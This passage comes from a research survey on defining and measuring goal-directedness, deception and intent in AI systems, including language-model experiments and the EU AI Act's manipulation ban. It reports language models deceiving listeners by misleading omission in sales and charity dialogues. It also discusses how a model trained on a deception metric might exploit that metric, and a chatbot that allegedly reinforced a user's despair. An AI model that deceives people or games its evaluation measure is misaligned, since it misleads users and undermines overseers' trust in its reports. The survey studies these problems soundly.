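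Neither result separates Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations from the sensible one, because they all predict the same behaviour in every environment. To tell them apart, we would have to change the reward without changing the planner. Given a known new reward, a rational planner pursues it, an anti-rational one avoids it, and an indifferent one behaves as before. Changing only the reward is easy if a program stores its goal separately. It is also possible if we treat the training process as the planner, since engineers can retrain a recommender with a different reward and observe how the new one behaves. But a finished network may have no separate part that holds its reward.

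*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of a rational agent that refers to a system's internal states. A system qualifies if those states change as a rational agent's beliefs would and if it acts optimally given those beliefs. This excludes explanations that fit only the outward behaviour. McGregor and colleagues note that this general approach still usually leaves more than one explanation.

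Examining a system's internals may be most useful for finding out what it believes, which Bellot and colleagues' observer couldn't see. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid toward a goal square. They argue that identifying a goal from behaviour alone requires assumptions, such as optimal choices and perfect generalisation, that are unlikely to hold for such agents. Their probes could decode from the model's activations roughly where it was, where the goal was, and several of its next moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map, so a move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may make sense on the map the model is using.

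A model's representation of the goal square's location doesn't show that the model's goal is to reach the square, since a model whose goal was to avoid it would need the same information. Researchers could test which goal the model has by altering the represented location and checking whether the model moves towards the new location or away from it.

Even complete access to a program's code leaves its goals open to interpretation. Suppose one recommender maximises clicks and another minimises missed clicks. An engineer could tell them apart by reading the code, but nobody would describe the second as an irrational system that wants users not to click.

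## Experiments that measure goal-directedness in AI systems

The proofs allow almost any disagreement about a system's goals, but the definitions might disagree much less about systems that people actually train. Researchers have measured goal-directedness in small simulated worlds and in language models. Most of these experiments use only one definition, so there is little evidence about whether different measures agree.

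### Two scores for one policy

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On 30% of its moves, wind also pushes it up one square. It gets 10 points in a goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, researchers found the best policy for goal regions of one to four squares and scored each policy in two ways. One score measures how well the stated reward predicts the policy. The other uses a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicts the policy.

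| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the stated reward | Highest MEG found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

These scores are far above the mouse's 0.69 because they add up over many moves.

With only one goal square, few policies do well, so the reward predicts much of what the agent will do. With four, an agent can do well by heading for any of them, but the best policy always heads for the nearest ones. The stated reward doesn't predict this, while a utility function that rewards only those squares does. The policy does just as well under that function, so the second score stays high.

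Both scores are right. The first measures the evidence that the agent is trying to reach the region as a whole, and the second measures the evidence that it is trying to reach anything. Someone who saw only the first score would think the agent with four goal squares was half as goal-directed as the agent with one, although both play perfectly.

The search can get stuck before it finds the best utility function, so all the numbers in the last column of the table may be too low. This may explain the first row, where the search's best score is lower than the score for the stated reward. That couldn't happen if the search always found the best function, because the stated reward is one of the functions it covers.

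MacDermott and colleagues also scored agents that sometimes move at random. When 10% of moves were random, the score for the stated reward was 2.4 and the best score found was 26.1. If this experiment used the same world with one goal square, the random moves cut the first score by 94% and the second by 24%. This is probably because MEG assumes that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. An agent that moves at random beside a cliff makes both equally often, so the stated reward predicts its behavior badly. The search can find a utility function under which the serious mistakes matter less.

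Orseau and colleagues' definition would probably rate this agent as more goal-directed, because it models an agent's mistakes as random moves with a fixed probability. The two definitions could therefore give very different results for an agent that plays well 90% of the time, just because they make different assumptions about how agents fail.

### Effort compared with ability

An agent can also fail because it isn't able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from goal-directedness, which they define as how far a system uses the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

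$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the reward the system gets, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the reward from acting at random, and the maximum is the highest reward a system with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse.

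This measure and MEG can rank systems in opposite orders. Neither paper makes the comparison, but both formulas are easy to apply to three mice that can go toward the cheese or away from it:

| Mouse | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|
| Has a poor sense of smell, does its best, and finds the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 1 |
| Has a perfect sense of smell but finds the cheese only 85% of the time | 0.27 | 0.7 |
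| Has a perfect sense of smell and always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | −1 |

The disagreement about the first mouse depends partly on how we model what the mouse observes. If we model it as observing the unreliable smell instead of the cheese's true position, it always makes the best choice given its observation, and its MEG rises to 0.69. This works for limits on what a system can perceive, but it is less clear how to do the same for a system that is bad at arithmetic or planning.

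Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks, on four tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring blocks as often as they like with an error of about 10% each time;
- work out how to divide blocks of known heights into two towers of nearly equal height;
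- work out that division and build the towers, while the simulation randomly changes a fifth of the actions and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia;
- do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested it on each step separately. For example, they asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it made errors of that size when choosing blocks, and compared this with the tower it actually built.

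Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't.

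Conversation length was not the main problem, although language models often do worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

The scores also differ from task performance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers when that was its only task, but no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the larger task, but they scored very high because they did about as well as expected from their results on its separate parts.

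The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also tried two simpler measures: whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, and how many times it measured a block when that was its only task. The first gave a similar order except for the three Gemini models among the eight. The second gave a similar order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only when they used each model's median number of measurements. The averages showed a much weaker trend because some less capable models got stuck repeating the same measurement.

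They judge this agreement from charts, so its strength is hard to tell. The agreement with the number of measurements is a little more impressive than it looks, because a model that measures a block many times in the separate task makes smaller errors there. Those smaller errors raise the estimate of its ability, which lowers its main score for building the same tower.

Encouragement changed the scores only moderately. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when the prompt suggested that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability.

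The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. A model that made little effort on either would seem less able than it was, and therefore more goal-directed. The method also considers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively.

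### A classifier for policies

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to measure goal-directedness from inside a language model, although their definition concerns behaviour. They compare how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to result from choosing actions at random. To estimate this, they generate equal numbers of both kinds of policy and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from optimisation, the policy's score is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

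They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in nearly every state. They expect a policy that does well with such rewards to look further ahead, because a reward may be many steps away.

The first experiment used small random worlds with 10 states and four actions. The best clue that a policy had been optimised was that it rarely chose to stay in the same state. An agent that stays where it started will usually miss better rewards elsewhere, so the clue is reasonable, but a classifier might learn from it to detect movement instead of goals.

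Xu and Rivera used a game in which a taxi has to collect and deliver a passenger to compare their classifiers with a definition by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He calls a policy coherent if one consistent set of long-term values for the states could explain all its choices. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no such set of values could explain its choices. The classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same scores as before. The scores also hardly changed when Xu and Rivera changed every action but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before. They concluded that the classifiers were measuring something other than Wentworth's coherence, perhaps how often the taxi stayed still.

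They also considered whether the problem lay in Wentworth's definition. As a taxi agent trained for longer, its estimates of long-term value moved further from what his definition requires, though one might have expected them to move closer. They grant that this comparison probably isn't fair to him. The experiment showed that the two measures disagree, but not which one is wrong.

The language model experiment used copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, trained on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), and others from one random token per text, as a rough equivalent of a sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activations could then rank models trained on a different set of problems by sparsity. It rated those trained on one token per text highest, those trained on ten lower, and those trained on every token lowest.

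The training left a trace that the classifier could detect, but the trace probably has little to do with goals, because learning from one random token doesn't give a model anything more distant to aim for. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of their training process, since they tested it on only one type of model.

### When behaviour and internals disagree

In their February 2026 evaluation of GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues examined both how well the agent reached its goal square and what its activations contained. The agent made optimal moves 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, but only 67% were optimal in mazes.

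They then altered the grids without changing the task's difficulty, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to the look of particular grids.

A useless key had more effect on the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally good and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The agent's behaviour is consistent with either a second, weaker goal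 of collecting keys or an old habit that distracted it from its only goal.

Arghal and colleagues' probes were more successful than the classifiers that Rajcic and Søgaard trained on raw weights. Even on the largest grids, the probes placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. They used the probes to draw the agent's internal map and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the internal map. They conclude that many of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

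This is plausible, but the 58% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of all moves in an open grid bring an agent closer to a randomly placed goal. Even a badly wrong map would therefore make many mistakes look like good moves. In mazes, where fewer moves can be right by luck, the share fell to 37%. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than the internal map (about 87% versus 82.5%), so the map must have made more good moves look bad than bad moves look good.

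Arghal and colleagues think this is because the probes gave a single position each for the agent and the goal, while the model's own representation of those positions was imprecise. When the researchers allowed several possible positions, the internal map explained more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as sensible.

The internal evidence changed as the model reasoned in writing before each move. The probes identified about 75% of the grid's squares correctly before the reasoning and 60% after it. Other probes, trained to predict the model's plan, got its next move right 42% of the time before the reasoning and 66% after. Information about the goal's location became harder to read just as the model was about to act on it. A researcher who looked for a stored goal only after the reasoning would therefore find weaker evidence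 of one than a researcher who looked before it.

In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information the probes had decoded. They replaced its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the move. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, had no effect. The probes may therefore have decoded a by-product of the process that chooses the moves.

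### Comparing measures on the same systems

Two other experiments from 2026 report several measures for the same models, though neither tests the formal definitions. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose their own goals while learning. During learning, GPT-5 repeated its previous goal 99% of the time and succeeded in 95% of its attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated its goal 60% of the time and succeeded in 59%. In a test drawn from the same distribution, GPT-5 got 25% right and Gemini got 96%. GPT-5 would therefore rank above Gemini on persistence but below it on how well a model prepares for later tasks.

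*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines the plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% or fewer for Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1. Across all the models, turns with plans that mentioned the objective gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. But most of the turns that mentioned it were probably Gemini's, and Gemini mentioned it more often when it already held many territories. The difference may reflect which model was playing, or how well the game was going, more than any effect of keeping the goal in mind.

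No published study seems to compare the main formal definitions on the same trained systems. One practical obstacle is that the definitions need different inputs. The agent-or-device probability needs a list of candidate devices, the adaptation test needs a chance for the system to learn about changes, and Everitt and colleagues' measure needs a task that divides into steps. A small grid environment could provide all three.

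The grids with two routes allow a rough comparison of MEG and GD if we treat the choice of route as a single decision, take collecting the key as the goal, and assume that the agent could always have collected it. The agent collected the key 67.3% of the time, which gives a MEG of 0.06 out of a possible 0.69 and a GD of 0.35 out of 1. The attraction to the key looks negligible on MEG and moderate on GD, but the difference is only one of scale, because for a single choice between two options both measures rise as the agent's rate of picking the key rises above chance.

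A larger comparison could show whether the measures still rank agents alike when the agents differ in ability, and whether the rankings stay the same when the grid is rotated or the prompt is reworded. Close agreement would make the choice of definition less urgent for the systems tested. It would not guarantee agreement elsewhere, because training may rarely produce the cases where the definitions disagree, such as a mouse that always runs left.

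If two measures of goal-directedness ranked systems differently, more data wouldn't settle which one to call "goal-directedness". A mouse with a perfect sense of smell might find the cheese more often, while a mouse with a poor one makes fuller use of its abilities. We could agree on both facts and still disagree about which mouse is more goal-directed. How often a system succeeds is more useful to an engineer who wants to predict what it will do next, but an engineer who worries about what it could do if something made it try harder also needs to know how much ability it is leaving unused.

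## Human judgements as a test of the definitions

If a formal definition is meant to capture an ordinary concept, we can test it by asking people about particular cases. When most people call something deceptive or intentional but it doesn't meet the definition, the definition is either wrong or defines something else. Researchers have made this comparison for deception, using conversations between language models. Psychologists have collected judgements about intent, many of them on cases involving a company chairman, that allow the same comparison.

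### Ratings of deceptive conversations

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures of deception with human ratings. Pairs of language models talk to each other in four tasks: a seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide books, hats and balls. In the first three, the conversation is about five facts, such as whether the house has a garage, and the speaker who might deceive knows which are true.

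Three of the measures use another language model to judge the speaker's statements. The other two use a language model's estimate of what the listener believes. Twenty people recruited online then rated 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 (least deceptive) to 5.

| Measure | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much less accurate the listener's beliefs became | 0.79 |
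| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of statements judged to be intended to deceive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of statements judged to be deliberately false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | Average rating of how deceptive each statement was | 0.58 |

The measures based on the listener's beliefs did best, probably because people can mislead without saying anything false. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The deception count for the conversation is zero, but the customer ends up with three false beliefs out of five.

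The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if we treat the 60 conversations as independent, the standard formula gives intervals of 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. The difference between those two could easily be due to chance. Each correlation also pools all four tasks, so we can't tell whether the order is the same within each task.

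More importantly, the conversations leave out most of the cases on which definitions of deception disagree. The speaker knew the facts, so no seller honestly thought that a damp flat was dry. Someone who thinks deception requires intent and someone who thinks a false belief is enough could therefore give most of these conversations the same rating. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment would understate deception if the listener were sceptical, and overstate it if she read too much into a minor cue. They say their experiment avoids these problems because its listener is rational, but this also means we can't learn from it what people think of a lie nobody believes.

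One of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples raises doubts about their estimates of belief. A charity worker talks to a donor at length about a planned community kitchen and avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. They attribute the positive misalignment score to this omission. But in the beliefs they list, the donor already thought at the start that the charity had helped 100 children. Her beliefs became less accurate because she came to think, falsely, that the charity had high overheads and was not planning a kitchen. It's hard to see how the worker's pitch could have produced either belief, so the score may partly reflect errors in the estimates.

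The instructions given to the models provide another check on the measure. In the house task, five of the eight models had higher belief misalignment when told to be honest than when told to lie. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. The paper suggests that models may overcorrect when asked to be truthful. The measure may instead be picking up something other than deception. Human ratings of the conversations under each instruction would help to decide between these explanations.

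The scores themselves are also easy to misread. In the house task, raw scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score about 0.67. The average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers ended up better informed on average, although the researchers treat scores of about 0.4 as a sign of considerable deception.

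The raters scored language models' conversations for deception when asked to. Their scores don't show whether they would have called a model deceptive without being asked, or whether they thought it intended anything. One could find out by giving people the same conversations and telling half of them that the seller was human.

### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants only to make as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Half of the participants instead read a version in which the programme helps the environment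 and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

Most people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but not that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. The order moves them into the enemy's line of fire in one version of the story and out of it in the other. The table compares people's answers with the results of applying two definitions of intent to the same stories.

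| Side effect | People who called it intentional | Counterfactual test | Direct or oblique intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairman harms the environment | 82% | Not intended | Intended |
| The chairman helps the environment | 23% | Not intended | Intended |
| The lieutenant puts soldiers in the line of fire | 77% | Not intended | Intended |
| The lieutenant takes soldiers out of the line of fire | 30% | Not intended | Intended |

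The chairman would start the programme even if the environment were going to be harmed or helped anyway, so he intends neither effect under the counterfactual test. He foresees both as virtually certain, so he obliquely intends both. Each definition therefore disagrees with most people about one version of each story. Changing the threshold for "virtually certain" wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because he foresees the harm and the help equally well. Neither definition considers whether the side effect is bad.

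The results had some influence on philosophers' definitions. Alfred Mele, who had held that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, withdrew that view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

One explanation is that people say "intentionally" when they want to blame someone. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful versions but 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones. The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people may call the harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. If so, the participants' answers would reflect how people express blame rather than their concept of intent.

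*Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* (Knobe) tested Adams and Steadman's explanation without using the word "intentionally". Knobe asked 77 people whether it sounded right to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment "in order to increase profits". He assumed that if people do something in order to achieve a goal, they do it intentionally. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant the sentence sounded right, the average was 0.6 for harm and −1 for help. This is evidence against Adams and Steadman's explanation, but 0.6 is only slightly above the midpoint. Some people may also have accepted the sentence because the chairman started the programme in order to increase profits, which is true in both versions.

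In the same paper, Knobe asked another 63 people either whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment "intentionally" or whether it was his "intention" to do so:

| Question | Yes, for harm | Yes, for help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

The percentages are rough because each group had only about 16 people, but the difference between the two questions about harm is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The counterfactual test matches answers to the second question much better, since it implies that neither effect was the chairman's intention. The same definition can therefore fit the ordinary use of "intention" well and the ordinary use of "intentionally" badly.

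### A definition that fits the chairman

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, argue that a single rule explains people's judgements of the chairman's case. On their account, people think an agent brought about an outcome intentionally if the agent's attitude toward that outcome caused it in the usual way, with attitudes and beliefs leading to a decision. The attitude can be positive, neutral or negative, so the agent doesn't have to want the outcome.

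Quillien and German's explanation draws on psychological models of how people judge causes. In these models, people imagine other ways things could have gone and check whether the outcome changes along with the suspected cause. They more readily imagine normal alternatives, in which things go as they usually do or as they should. We expect a chairman to care about the environment, so we imagine one who does. He would have rejected the harmful programme, so we judge that the real chairman's indifference caused the harm. But he would still have accepted the helpful programme, so we don't see the indifference as a cause of the help.

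The same reasoning applies to the recommender that showed a false headline about a bank. Per hundred users, that headline gets 37 clicks and costs 30 people money, while the accurate one gets 10 clicks and costs nobody money. If the recommender had counted each user's loss as equal to one missed click, the false headline would have scored 7 against the accurate one's 10, and the recommender would have shown the accurate one. The losses therefore depended on its indifference to them. By contrast, if a true warning about a failing bank gets 37 clicks and saves 30 people's money, a recommender that gave weight to those savings would show it too, so the savings don't depend on indifference.

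This account predicts that people who expect a recommender to care about users' savings will say it cost users money intentionally. But under both the counterfactual test and the adaptation test, the loss is a side effect. If people expect only the company to care about users' savings, they may say that the company caused the loss intentionally and the recommender didn't.

Quillien and German repeated the chairman experiment with 198 people online. On a scale from 1 to 9, average agreement that the chairman acted intentionally was 7.26 in the harm version and 3.06 in the help version. Average agreement that his not caring about the environment caused the outcome was 7.23 for harm and 4.42 for help, as their account predicts. In another study, one group rated whether a woman did 19 everyday things intentionally, from sweating to stealing peaches, and another group rated whether each depended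 on her wanting it to happen. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

The best evidence for Quillien and German's account comes from a case where its prediction is less obvious. Two members of a committee both vote to buy a professor new computers, though one almost always votes yes and the other almost always votes no. Many theories of the chairman effect predict that people will see the member who breaks a norm, here the one who usually votes no, as acting more intentionally. Their theory predicts this only when both votes are needed, and predicts the opposite when one is enough. The results matched both predictions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the intentionality of the member who usually votes no at 5.67 and the other member at 5.22 when both votes were needed, compared with 4.83 and 5.39 when one was enough. The differences are small, and the researchers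 excluded about a third of the 199 participants for failing comprehension or attention checks, but a general tendency to blame people who break norms would not easily explain the reversal.

Lucky successes are a harder test of the definitions. In an earlier experiment by Knobe, Jake wants to win a rifle contest, his hand slips, and the bullet hits the bull's-eye anyway. Only 28% of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% when he was an expert who made a perfect shot. The formal definitions based on an agent's reasons imply that he intended to hit the target in both versions. Quillien and German can explain the difference, because in most of the alternatives we imagine to the lucky shot, Jake wants to hit the target and misses. Quillien's *Luck and Intentional Action* extends this explanation to other successes that depend on chance.

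But when Jake is an equally bad shot and kills his aunt by luck, most people say that he killed her intentionally. The account implies that the immorality of his wish to kill her should make it seem more of a cause of her death, while his luck should make it seem less of one. Quillien and German concede that existing models don't predict which effect will be stronger, so they have to assume that the immorality matters more here. A court would also convict him, as it would the distant assassin, but the account doesn't yet explain why people agree with the court about the aunt and judge the contest differently.

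The definition of "intentionally" also uses the word "cause", so anything unclear about causation makes the definition unclear too. Quillien and German consider only theories on which an outcome depends on its causes, and leave aside those that require a physical process. If Hall is right that "cause" covers two concepts, the definition may cover two as well.

### Stable groups or changes of wording

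If a word covers a cluster of concepts, different groups of people might use it in different senses. According to Quillien and German, Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski proposed that "he did it intentionally" sometimes means that he had a motive to do it and sometimes that he knew it would result from his action. These senses are close to direct and oblique intent.

Knobe's results show that the disagreement isn't mainly between two fixed groups. People who always take "intentionally" to mean "had a motive" should say no to both versions of the chairman story, and people who always take it to mean "knew" should say yes to both. Participants were assigned a version at random, so if the groups were fixed, about the same percentage should have said yes to each. But 82% said yes to the harm and 23% to the help, so apart from sampling error, at least 59% of people would apparently change their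 answer with the story. Two senses could still explain this if the story determines which one people use, but we would then need to know why people think of knowledge when the chairman does harm and of motives when he helps.

The difference between "intention" and "intentionally" looks more like confusion. By the same calculation, at least 58% of people would say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but that this wasn't his intention. That contradicts the Simple View, which Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021) describe as the view that people do something intentionally only if they have an intention to do it. When Malle and Knobe asked students in the 1990s to define "intentionally", the students included an intention as one of the requirements.

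This is the best evidence in these studies that people's rules for the concept contradict their verdicts, but it's not very strong, because the students and the people in the park were different people, and people are often bad at stating the rules they follow. It would be more convincing to ask the same people both questions and then remind them of the Simple View. If they readily gave it up, they were probably never committed to it, but if they insisted on it and on both verdicts, their concept would be confused.

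I think these results make "intentionally" look more like an incompletely defined concept than a confused one. People's answers vary a lot, but Quillien and German predicted some of the variation in advance. "Intention" seems to be a separate concept, and the counterfactual test is already a reasonable definition of it.

### What the same studies suggest about harm

The committee experiment is also relevant to harm, although nobody was harmed in it. When one vote was enough, neither member's vote made a difference, because the other member's vote would have approved the computers anyway. Under a but-for test, then, neither vote caused the outcome. But when people rated their agreement that a member's wish caused the outcome on a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.95 for the usual voter and 4.20 for the unusual one, both above the midpoint of 4.

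This gives some support to definitions of harm that use actual causation, under which Alice's theft would still count as harming Bob even though Eve was about to rob him. The support is weak because the questions were about wishes and a welcome outcome, and people may judge thefts differently. To test the definitions directly, researchers could ask people about Alice and Eve, and then about the painless death that has the same causal model.

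The chairman experiment may help explain how people judge failures to act. People treated his not caring as a cause of the harm, which makes sense if they compared him with a chairman who cares as much as he should. The definitions of harm rely on similar comparisons, since handing over the golf clubs is the default for a shop assistant but not for a friend. If people generally choose their comparisons this way, a default that depends on norms reproduces a feature of ordinary thinking. Two people who disagree about what a friend owes Bob would then also disagree about whether the friend harmed him.

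### Whether definitions for machines should follow usage

Knobe writes that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and that we might decide side effects are unintentional whatever people usually say. Carnap would also allow a definition to depart from usage if that made it more useful. Quillien and German say their definition isn't meant to be built into a computer, since it relies on people's existing ability to reason about minds and causes.

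An engineer has a good reason to depart from human judgements here. The two chairmen make the same decision for the same reason, so a tool for finding out why a system acted should give the same result for both. If it counted harmful side effects as intended and helpful ones as unintended, she could change its result by changing her mind about what is harmful, without learning anything new about the system.

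The same definition could be misleading in a public statement. Suppose the company behind the recommender announces that its system "did not intentionally cost anyone money", which is true under the counterfactual test. If readers judge the recommender as people judged the chairman, most will take the statement to mean something false. The company could instead write that the system was not trying to cost anyone money but would have shown a different headline if it had given any real weight to people's losses.

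Usage also matters when developers train a model on a definition. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model to keep belief misalignment low. In the house task, its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Its reward depended on another model's estimates of the listener's beliefs, so it could have learned to exploit mistakes in those estimates. The measure's correlation of 0.79 with human ratings before training doesn't rule this out, so people would need to rate the trained model's conversations too.

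## Which definitions laws and laboratories use

Regulators and AI companies have to decide what counts as deceptive or intended without waiting for researchers to agree. If institutions with different jobs choose different definitions that suit those jobs, that is some evidence that each word covers several related concepts. Differences between people doing the same job may just be inconsistency.

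### A ban that doesn't depend on intent

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes its main wording, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the system must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and do so in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that all the conditions must hold.

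The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone tried to distort behaviour. *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, from AI Law Decoded, reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban even when the distortion happens "without the intent of the provider or deployer". The EU took this approach from its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer protection law. The law firm Arthur Cox also concludes that the ban doesn't require intention. So the company in the bank story couldn't defend itself by showing that it had built the recommender only to get clicks.

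This suits the purpose of the ban, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. A woman who withdraws her savings because of a false headline loses the same control over that decision whether or not anyone meant her to make it.

The ban still depends partly on intent. The word "effect" applies to the distortion of behaviour, but the techniques must still be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The wording leaves unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive", and whose purpose counts. According to DLA Piper's summary of the draft guidelines, no human has to intend to deceive, and it is enough that the AI system deploys the techniques. That leaves open what makes a technique purposefully manipulative when no person had that purpose. A regulator could consider what the system aims at,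 which raises the disputes about goal-directedness again, or whether the technique works by misleading people, which is close to functional deception.

The dispute about harm also affects the ban, because "a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made" is a but-for test. If a rival platform would have shown the user the same headline, the company could argue that it didn't change her decision. A court could reply that the right comparison is with an accurate headline, but it would then be choosing a baseline. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes some clear cases of deception. If an AI system sold the dry flat by inventing an inspection, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because the buyer would gain 40.

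In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), Joshua Krook, of the University of Antwerp, uses a different concept of manipulation, with three components: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and plausible deniability. The incentive can belong to someone else, such as a company that profits when users keep talking to its chatbot. He doesn't say the same of the intention, and he notes that it may be impossible to prove in criminal law that an AI system had criminal intent.

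Krook's main example is a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that allegedly reinforced his despair. Krook calls this almost a textbook case of AI manipulation, but he describes only the chatbot's messages and the change in the man, and doesn't identify an intention. In practice he seems to judge manipulation by its effect, as the Act does.

Krook argues that the Act probably won't prevent such cases. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but a chatbot can harm someone over months through messages that each seem insignificant, which would make it hard to identify the technique that distorted the person's behaviour. Krook also doubts that requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine would help much, because people become attached to chatbots they know are machines, and some evidence suggests that the labels increase their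 trust.

### Two proposals for attributing intent

Criminal liability usually requires a culpable state of mind, and an AI system is not a legal person that could have one. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine the system after a harm for evidence about the people who built and used it. The system's goal-directedness would be evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes would be evidence of their foresight, and its safety features would be evidence of the care they took.

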